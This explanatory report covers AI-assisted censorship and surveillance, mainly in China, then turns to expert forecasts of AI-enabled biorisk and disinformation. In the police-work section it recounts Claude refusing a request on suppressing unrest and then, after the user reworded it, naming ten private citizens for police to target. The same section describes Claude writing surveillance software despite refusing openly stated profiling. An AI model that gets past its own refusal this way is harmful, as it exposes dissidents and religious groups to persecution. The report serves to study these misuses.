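Simple software can remove messages automatically, as can advanced AI. In September 2025, a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, by the Hong Kong activist Law (2026), describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a private joke about immortality. The message vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague, and the same thing happened when another user tried the phrase. A simple keyword filter could have removed both messages.

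A government may not need AI to identify who wrote a post. China has required internet services to register users' real names since at least 2012. AI is more useful for linking one person's accounts across platforms, or for recognising a face or voice.

### The cost of reading a million posts

Human reviewers in China earn low wages. In a sample of 100 job advertisements from 2025, Ryan and colleagues found that the most common salary range was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840. If a reviewer earns the midpoint of $630 and reads 1,000 posts a day for 22 days a month, each post costs about 2.9 cents in wages.

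Suppose the model processes 500 tokens (short pieces of text) for each post, including the instructions for judging it, and that a million tokens cost 10 cents. The reading speed and the shares of posts sent to reviewers in the table are also assumptions.

| Method | Posts that people read | Wages | Model | Total per million posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 1,000,000 | $28,600 | $0 | $28,600 |
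| A keyword list sends 5% to people | 50,000 | $1,430 | Almost $0 | $1,430 |
| A language model sends 1% to people | 10,000 | $286 | $50 | $336 |

The language model costs almost 99 percent less than having people read everything, and about 77 percent less than a keyword list, which censors used long before language models. The saving over the keyword list comes entirely from sending fewer posts to human reviewers. If the model sent them 5 percent of posts, as the list does, it would cost slightly more than the list, though it might catch posts that the list would miss.

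Most of the remaining cost is wages, so even a free model would reduce the total only from $336 to $286. A model that needed half as many human checks would save more, so companies have a reason to make reviewers train the software. According to the job advertisements, reviewers would do this by reporting the system's mistakes and new slang.

Law considers it unclear whether AI has reduced China's total spending on public security. One Taiwanese estimate put that spending at 1,332 billion yuan in 2019, more than the official military budget of 1,190 billion. Even if AI makes it cheaper to read what people write, total spending might not fall, because a government may choose to read more for the same money.

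### A leaked dataset and a market for censorship

In March 2025, TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* described a database of 133,000 examples for a language model that flags content the Chinese government might consider sensitive. The examples included a complaint about rural poverty, a news report about a corrupt party member and a plea for help against police extorting entrepreneurs. The database also held instructions for sorting and ranking posts in 38 categories, some as ordinary as sports and culture, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025).

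In the early 2010s, Chinese censors mostly left such complaints alone unless they might lead to street protests. The database could mean that the government has become less tolerant, or that machines have made it affordable to track complaints it once ignored. But flagged posts were not necessarily deleted, and officials may have wanted some of them as information. Nobody has established exactly where the data came from. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the database and called it clear evidence that the government or its affiliates want to use language models in this way. This is evidence of intent, but the leak does not show how many posts the system processed or what happened to their authors.

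Ryan and colleagues provide better evidence that AI censorship is in regular use, because they draw on procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. Chinese law makes every platform responsible for what its users post. Small companies can't easily build their own filters, so they buy them from Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. The government thus gets cheaper and faster censorship from companies competing for customers, without developing the software itself.

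Much of what outsiders know about these products comes from the companies that sell them. Eefung, a smaller company that monitors public opinion for government and business clients, says its software makes writing reports more than ten times as efficient. A buyer might never check that figure. The job advertisements are more convincing evidence of the software's limits, since companies would not keep paying people for their "political acumen" if software could replace it.

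Minority languages are the clearest case of AI extending censorship to speech that censors could not easily read. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, too few for companies to profit from advanced models in their languages. DeepSeek and other commercial Chinese models handle these languages badly. The state has therefore funded the development of such models itself. A national laboratory at Minzu University of China, established in 2023, is developing models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Its aims include building a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" and monitoring these languages in neighbouring countries. In 2025, platforms were still advertising for reviewers who could read Uyghur and Tibetan, so the models had not yet replaced human reviewers.

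### Police work with a chatbot

Between January and July 2026, Anthropic banned a series of accounts that had used Claude for surveillance. In one case, a Chinese intelligence unit concerned with religion had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhist groups and the leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church. For each person, Claude filled in a template with fields for scandals and other possible leverage.

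There were thousands of files, but many could be shallow or wrong, and Anthropic could not see what officials did with them. In another Chinese case, Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after the user reworded the request, Claude named ten private citizens for the police to target. It recommended measures that included intercepting people on their way to file complaints, coercive interviews and close monitoring. The advice was specific enough to act on, but it is not known whether the police followed it.

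An Iranian unit used Claude to help analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition accounts to watch. One person reading 1,000 posts each working day would have needed about seven months to get through them. A second Iranian unit used Claude to build a browser extension that looked like a tool for checking prayer times but collected users' identities from social networks. Code that collects names from a web page looks much the same whether it is for a marketing company or the secret police. Claude refused openly stated requests for profiling, but it agreed to write much of the surveillance software.

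These governments already had analysts and programmers, so AI mainly saved them labour. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, likewise thinks that AI lowers the cost of watching people but that governments still go after the same targets as before, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

Two other cases come closer to showing that AI gives more people the means to monitor others. In Mali, one person, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to build a system for the state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It can collect calls and text messages, recognise a speaker's voice on different phones and compile a file on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but this person had the check for one removed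 from the part of the system that compiles the files. In the other, an operator in China who spoke no Arabic used Claude to write to people in Syria in the local dialect, hoping to recruit informants on Uyghur units in the Syrian army. States have long hired engineers and interpreters for such work, but one person with an AI subscription could now do it without them.

The effects of the account bans varied. When Anthropic bans an analyst who relies on Claude every day, the analyst has to work without it until they find another model. The Malian system runs a local model on its own computers, so banning the consultant's account did not stop the surveillance. The Chinese operators could turn to Chinese models, and nobody has measured how much worse their work would have been without Claude.

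### Protests, weather and facial recognition

Measuring whether AI strengthens a government's control requires comparing places that have more AI with places that have less. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for facial-recognition software in China. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports, and matched them by place and date with contracts in which local police and other security agencies bought software from facial-recognition companies.

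Prefectures, the administrative areas below a province, bought more of this software in the quarter after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had increased only slightly before the unrest.

Some other change, such as an economic slump, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which officials do not control. When protests break out in several parts of China, a thunderstorm may keep people at home in one city while people in another go out. Unrest they predicted from these differences in weather was also followed by more purchases, with an estimated effect of 0.35 to 0.38.

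It was harder to find out whether the software then reduced unrest. Police buy most of it where unrest is common, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. The researchers instead asked whether weather that favours protest had less effect in places that already owned more of the software. In simplified form, they estimated:

unrest = a × favourable weather + b × (favourable weather × software already bought) + other factors

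In their first version, a one-standard-deviation improvement in the weather for protest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average amount of software. Where the amount of software was one standard deviation above average, the rise was 0.69, about a quarter less. A similar increase in both software and high-resolution cameras cut the weather's effect by at least half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, so recognising people in the pictures seems to have mattered more than filming them.

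The size of the effect is uncertain. In the version of the analysis with the most controls, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 2 percent to just over 50 percent. Although officials could not control the weather, they chose how much software to buy, so prefectures that bought more may also have repressed protest in other ways. Beraja and colleagues tested several such explanations. Facial-recognition contracts with hospitals, schools and other public bodies outside security had no clear effect on unrest, which makes it less likely that well-run or technically advanced local governments explain the result. Differences in past unrest did not explain it.

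News reports of protests could also have become rarer even if protests did not. However, censors treat protests, demands and threats differently, and the results were similar for all three, which makes this explanation less likely. The study is good evidence that AI helped the police limit unrest, but it covers cameras in public places, not the censorship of posts, and its data predate today's language models.

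Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after buying the software, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs. This partly supports the argument that AI lets rulers depend on fewer people. Two years after their first contract with a security agency in a prefecture with recent unrest, the companies had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 percent, and their chance of starting to export had tripled. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

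### Laws and shutdowns

Governments can use AI to censor people indirectly, by making companies automate censorship. China requires platforms to find and remove content that threatens state power or social order. Elsewhere, a law that punishes platforms for leaving forbidden posts up, but not for deleting lawful ones, gives them a similar incentive to automate censorship. Even a law with a good purpose carries this risk. The United States now requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent, according to *Freedom on the Net 2026*, the annual survey by the American organisation Freedom House (Vesteinsson, 2026). Civil society groups support the aim but warn that the law has too few safeguards against false reports.

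Laws can also make people who write online easier to identify. By June 2026, 10 of the 38 countries in the survey had proposed, passed or begun enforcing age checks for social media or other non-pornographic content. A Turkish bill would run these checks through a government identity system, which would tie every social media account to a real name. Turkey already imprisons people for what they write online, and this system would leave the police with less need for AI to identify them.

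Freedom House warned in 2023 that AI lets governments "enhance and refine online censorship" (Taipei Times, 2023). Its 2026 survey found that internet freedom had declined for the sixteenth year in a row. Most of that decline came before ChatGPT, so the trend alone is not evidence that language models caused it. The greatest improvement was in Bangladesh, where protesters had forced out a repressive government.

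The worst and crudest censorship in the latest survey was in Iran, which cut most of its population off from the internet for about 88 days after the United States and Israel attacked in February 2026. Iranian security units were using AI to watch opponents in the same period, so AI evidently did not replace the shutdown. A government can use AI to identify dissidents in ordinary times and still shut down the internet when it fears losing control.

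Selective censorship depends on access to the posts. Chinese law requires Chinese platforms to cooperate, but Beijing could not remove the recording of Xi and Putin from foreign platforms. Governments without power over a platform can filter network traffic instead, and China exports equipment for this. Freedom House (2025) reports that Pakistan installed new technology from a Chinese company that helps maintain the Great Firewall. Law describes leaked material on other Chinese exports in which AI assigns suspicion scores to users or traffic patterns and human analysts decide what to do next.

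### Mistakes and ways around

Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes when banned posts are rare. Suppose one post in a thousand breaks the rules, and a model catches 95 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of the rest. Out of a million posts, it flags 950 that break the rules and 9,990 that do not, so about 91 percent of the flagged posts are harmless. A censor who doesn't mind deleting harmless posts can accept these errors, but they are much more serious if the police use the results to decide whom to question. Ryan and colleagues describe a policing system in Xinjiang that wrongly classified some people as high-risk and that officers had orders to follow without question.

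People also invent puns and code words, or say nothing, which leaves software with fewer examples of dissent to learn from. Researchers call this the "authoritarian data problem". Law writes that adding posts from foreign platforms does not make up for the missing examples, partly because people outside China write about politics differently. Law therefore advises Chinese users of foreign platforms to write plainly, so they do not teach censors new code words.

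This problem is probably smaller for language models than for older software, which needed many labelled examples of each new expression. An operator can explain a new code word to a language model in one sentence. But someone has to notice the word first, and a few hours' delay may be enough for a protest that lasts an afternoon. Some protests also give a text filter no words to detect, as when people in China held up blank sheets of paper to protest against COVID-19 restrictions.

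The same technology can help people get around censorship. A model that police use to read Tibetan could also translate foreign news for Tibetans, or their reports for journalists abroad. Researchers have long used satellite images to document human rights abuses, and AI could help them search more images. Chinese police used Claude to monitor several accounts, including that of "Teacher Li", who collects protest footage and censored news from inside China. Translation software could bring such material to many more readers.

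However, governments can exploit the demand for these tools. Anthropic found an Iranian operator who was preparing to spread spyware through web pages that offered ways around censorship, so people looking for uncensored news could have ended up under surveillance. During an internet shutdown, most online tools stop working. An open-weight model that someone had already downloaded could still translate and answer questions, but it would have no information about events after its training.

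## Expert surveys and forecasts

There are no known AI-assisted biological attacks from which to estimate the likelihood of one, and trials cannot show how many people would attempt one. Forecasters have to weigh these unknowns along with the trial results to reach a single estimate. The median biosecurity expert thinks a large human-caused epidemic is unlikely in any one year, but about five times as likely if AI masters practical virology. Surveys on disinformation mostly measure how serious respondents think the problem is, and researchers who study it have tended to blame partisanship and social media platforms more than AI.

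### From 0.3 to 1.5 percent

A conditional forecast estimates the probability of an event if something else happens first. Someone who forecasts epidemics in 2028 has to guess both how capable AI will be and how dangerous that capability is. If the question states the capability, forecasters only have to judge the danger, and people who disagree about the pace of AI can find out whether they also disagree about its risks.

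Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The participants then revised their estimates for 13 scenarios about what AI could do. Superforecasters are people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, usually on political questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 27 of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew one or the other.

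The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The higher estimate is five times the lower (1.5 ÷ 0.3) and exceeds it by 1.2 percentage points (1.5 − 0.3). The ratio measures how much AI changes an old danger, but not how large the danger is. A rise from 0.001 to 0.005 percent is also fivefold, yet it adds only one three-hundredth as much risk. The absolute increase measures how much harm is at stake. If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, 1.2 points would mean 1,200 more expected deaths a year, and the true figure would be higher because 100,000 is the minimum. But if the starting risk were 30 percent, the same 1.2-point increase would be a small proportional change.

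Even the ratio depends on what the 0.3 percent includes. It is an unconditional forecast, so it already allows for some chance that AI reaches the stated level. For any one forecaster, the estimates should fit together like this, where E is the epidemic and C is the capability:

P(E) = P(C) × P(E if C) + P(not C) × P(E if not C)

If a forecaster gives the capability a 10 percent chance of arriving, and puts the risk at 0.3 percent overall and 1.5 percent with the capability, the implied risk without it is about 0.17 percent. AI at that level would then multiply the risk by about nine, rather than by the five obtained from dividing 1.5 by 0.3.

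A conditional forecast also doesn't isolate the effect of the capability it names. An AI that matched expert virologists would probably have improved at much else, and forecasters may have raised their estimates partly for that reason. This might explain why the median expert put the risk slightly lower, at 1.25 percent, in a scenario where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus than in one where AI had achieved a good test score. Making a virus is a much greater practical achievement than passing a test, so either the experts inferred a lot from the test score or their estimates are too rough to support a fine comparison.

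*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert judgement and finds a similar increase. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent if AI enabled another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085). The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Forecasting Research Institute also helped run this study's survey.

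### What the experts expect safeguards to do

In the scenario with a risk of 1.25 percent, the median expert lowered the estimate to 0.4 percent if companies kept the weights of their most advanced models closed and prevented users from getting around the models' refusals, and if major economies also required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove almost nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points).

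This forecast is encouraging, but it assumes that the rules would work, which has not been tested here. It also assumes that capable models stay closed, while several developers release open-weight ones.

### A condition met five years early

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. Williams and colleagues then worked with SecureBio to test OpenAI's o3 and found that it had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the median expert's forecast for 2028 should therefore have risen to 1.5 percent.

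For the later paper *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 percent, even though o3 had already passed the test. The comparison is inexact because the later survey asked different people and also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. Still, the original experts may have overestimated how much they, or people like them, would worry once AI passed the test.

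The later panel also predicted the results of the Active Site laboratory trial. The table gives each group's median prediction for the share of beginners who would finish all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because experts forget how hard a task is for a beginner. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

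Forecasters expected AI to pass a difficult test much later than it did, and they overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. Both errors suggest that they assumed too close a link between test scores and practical ability.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Their median estimate would rise to 0.7 percent if a new trial found that 25 percent of beginners succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, and to 1.3 percent if half of the beginners succeeded with AI.

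The forecasters' median prediction was that 7 percent of beginners using AI would succeed in a trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. These figures look low now that Rodriguez and colleagues have traced many of the failures to bad advice that newer models no longer give. The forecast also seems to repeat the earlier mistake of expecting AI to improve slowly.

### Why leaders rank disinformation above weapons

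The World Economic Forum surveyed 1,105 people from business, universities, governments and other organisations for its *Global Risks Report 2026*. Respondents rated the "likely impact (severity)" of global risks on a scale from 1 to 7, and the Forum ranked 33 risks by their average scores.

| Risk | Next two years | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2nd | 4th |
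| Censorship and surveillance | 14th | 15th |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28th | 20th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30th | 5th |

This is nearly the reverse of the order in AI companies' policies, which put weapons first. The phrase "likely impact" probably explains much of the difference. A nuclear or biological attack could do far more damage in a day than false stories do in a year, so 28th place makes sense only if respondents ranked weapons lower because an attack is unlikely. Company policies are based first on how bad the worst case would be. The ranking also varied by age. Respondents under 30 ranked weapons tenth over a ten-year horizon, according to the World Economic Forum.

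The ranking does not measure what AI adds, because someone could put misinformation second on account of dishonest politicians or partisan television. AI's low short-term rank suggests that many respondents were not thinking mainly of chatbots. But the Forum suggests that respondents may have ranked AI low because they counted it as part of other risks, including misinformation.

### What misinformation researchers blame

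*A survey of expert views on misinformation* (Altay, Berriche and colleagues, 2023) asked 150 academics why people believe and share misinformation. Partisanship was the most common answer, with 93 percent calling it a key reason for belief and 96 percent a key reason for sharing. Fewer than half blamed a lack of access to reliable news. These answers fit the argument that demand limits misinformation more than supply does, although Altay also co-wrote that argument. The academics answered within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so their views cannot establish how today's AI affects misinformation.

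Asked whether misinformation had played a decisive role in the 2016 American election, 54 percent of psychologists agreed and 73 percent of political scientists disagreed. Psychologists often study belief in experiments, whereas political scientists more often study votes, which are harder to shift. The results of a survey on disinformation can therefore depend on which fields the respondents come from.

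More recent surveys come from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a research organisation based in Switzerland. The share of its respondents who expected the information environment to worsen rose from 54 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025, according to IPIE's *Trust Under Threat* (2025). The Social Science Research Council's *IPIE Global Expert Survey 2026* (2026) puts the latest figure at three in four, among 470 experts in 71 countries. Their biggest concern is still unaccountable platforms, but they increasingly worry about generative AI, especially video.

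AI looks more threatening when a survey asks only about AI. For *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) surveyed 54 specialists, 39 percent of them AI researchers or developers. Seventy-eight percent named election interference by deepfake video as an urgent risk, and political deepfake videos scored 6.31 out of 7 for threat. The survey did not ask them to compare deepfakes with politicians' lies or platforms' choices, so its results do not contradict IPIE's.

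Leaders and researchers can therefore give different answers without disagreeing about the facts. Leaders rated the harm from misinformation as a whole, while researchers were mostly explaining where it comes from. A minister or chief executive may also remember one damaging rumour, whereas a researcher who studies ordinary users sees how little misinformation most of them encounter. Neither group is neutral, and people who think disinformation is harmless rarely make a career of studying it. Response rates were also low, at 17 percent for IPIE in 2025 and 12 percent for Loth and colleagues.

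### A missing number for censorship

None of these studies gives a probability that AI will make censorship worse. The World Economic Forum's rating comes closest, but it combines censorship with surveillance and does not separate the effect of AI from other causes. There is therefore no ratio or absolute increase to compare with those for epidemics. A government that ranked the three harms by forecast risk would have to leave censorship out, and people could easily mistake its omission for a low estimate.

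Censorship would in some ways be easier to forecast than an epidemic. Freedom House scores internet freedom in dozens of countries every year, so forecasters could predict how many scores will fall by a set amount. They could also make a second forecast that assumes AI can reliably read minority languages. They would learn how accurate they were within a year or two. They would still struggle to say how much of any fall was due to AI, because governments also censor with laws, arrests and shutdowns.

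### How much weight the numbers can bear

A median can hide wide disagreement. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the yearly risk of an outbreak at 0.005 percent or less, while another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high. The answers moved closer together in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's predictions as well as the trial results, so they may have been copying each other as much as learning from the trial.

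Shared opinions also make a panel less informative than its size suggests. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r, the average of n forecasts is only as reliable as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. If r were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, 46 experts would be equivalent to about two independent ones. Adding a thousand more would barely help, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 ÷ r, which is two in this example. Nobody knows the real correlation, but some of the 46 experts were recruited from the same AI and biosecurity workshops, and many have probably read the same papers.

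The outcomes that experts forecast can also be vague. Parry and colleagues count laboratory accidents as human-caused, so their figure is not the risk of an attack alone. Investigators may never establish whether people caused a particular outbreak.

Forecasts of rare events are also almost impossible to check. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of an epidemic at 0.3 percent a year and another puts it at 1.5 percent. A year without an epidemic favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.012 (0.997 ÷ 0.985), so it would take almost 250 such years to favour it by 20 to 1. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve much sooner, and their skill may not carry over. The 15 forecasters who best predicted the Active Site trial gave a median that was only modestly lower, at 0.18 percent instead of 0.3.

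The usual defence of such forecasts is that policymakers have to rely on some estimate, and a government that declines to name one still acts as if the risk were high or low. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) defends an earlier exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in this way and calls its forecasts of biological catastrophe probably the best in the world. Participants debated in groups, heard from specialists and had incentives to be accurate. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both the experts and the superforecasters thought biological risks less likely to cause a catastrophe than nuclear weapons or AI. But even the best available forecast can be poor, and it can go out of date within weeks. The tournament ended in October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared.

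Policy requires some estimate, but it need not depend on an exact one. In the scenario where half of non-experts can make a virus, the experts' figures imply that safeguards would save at least 850 expected lives a year (0.85 percent of 100,000). If the experts overestimated the benefit tenfold, the figure would be 85. If checks on DNA orders are worth their cost at 85 lives, they are justified under either figure. A much more expensive or intrusive measure, such as mass surveillance, might be justified only by the higher figure, and these forecasts are too uncertain to support it.
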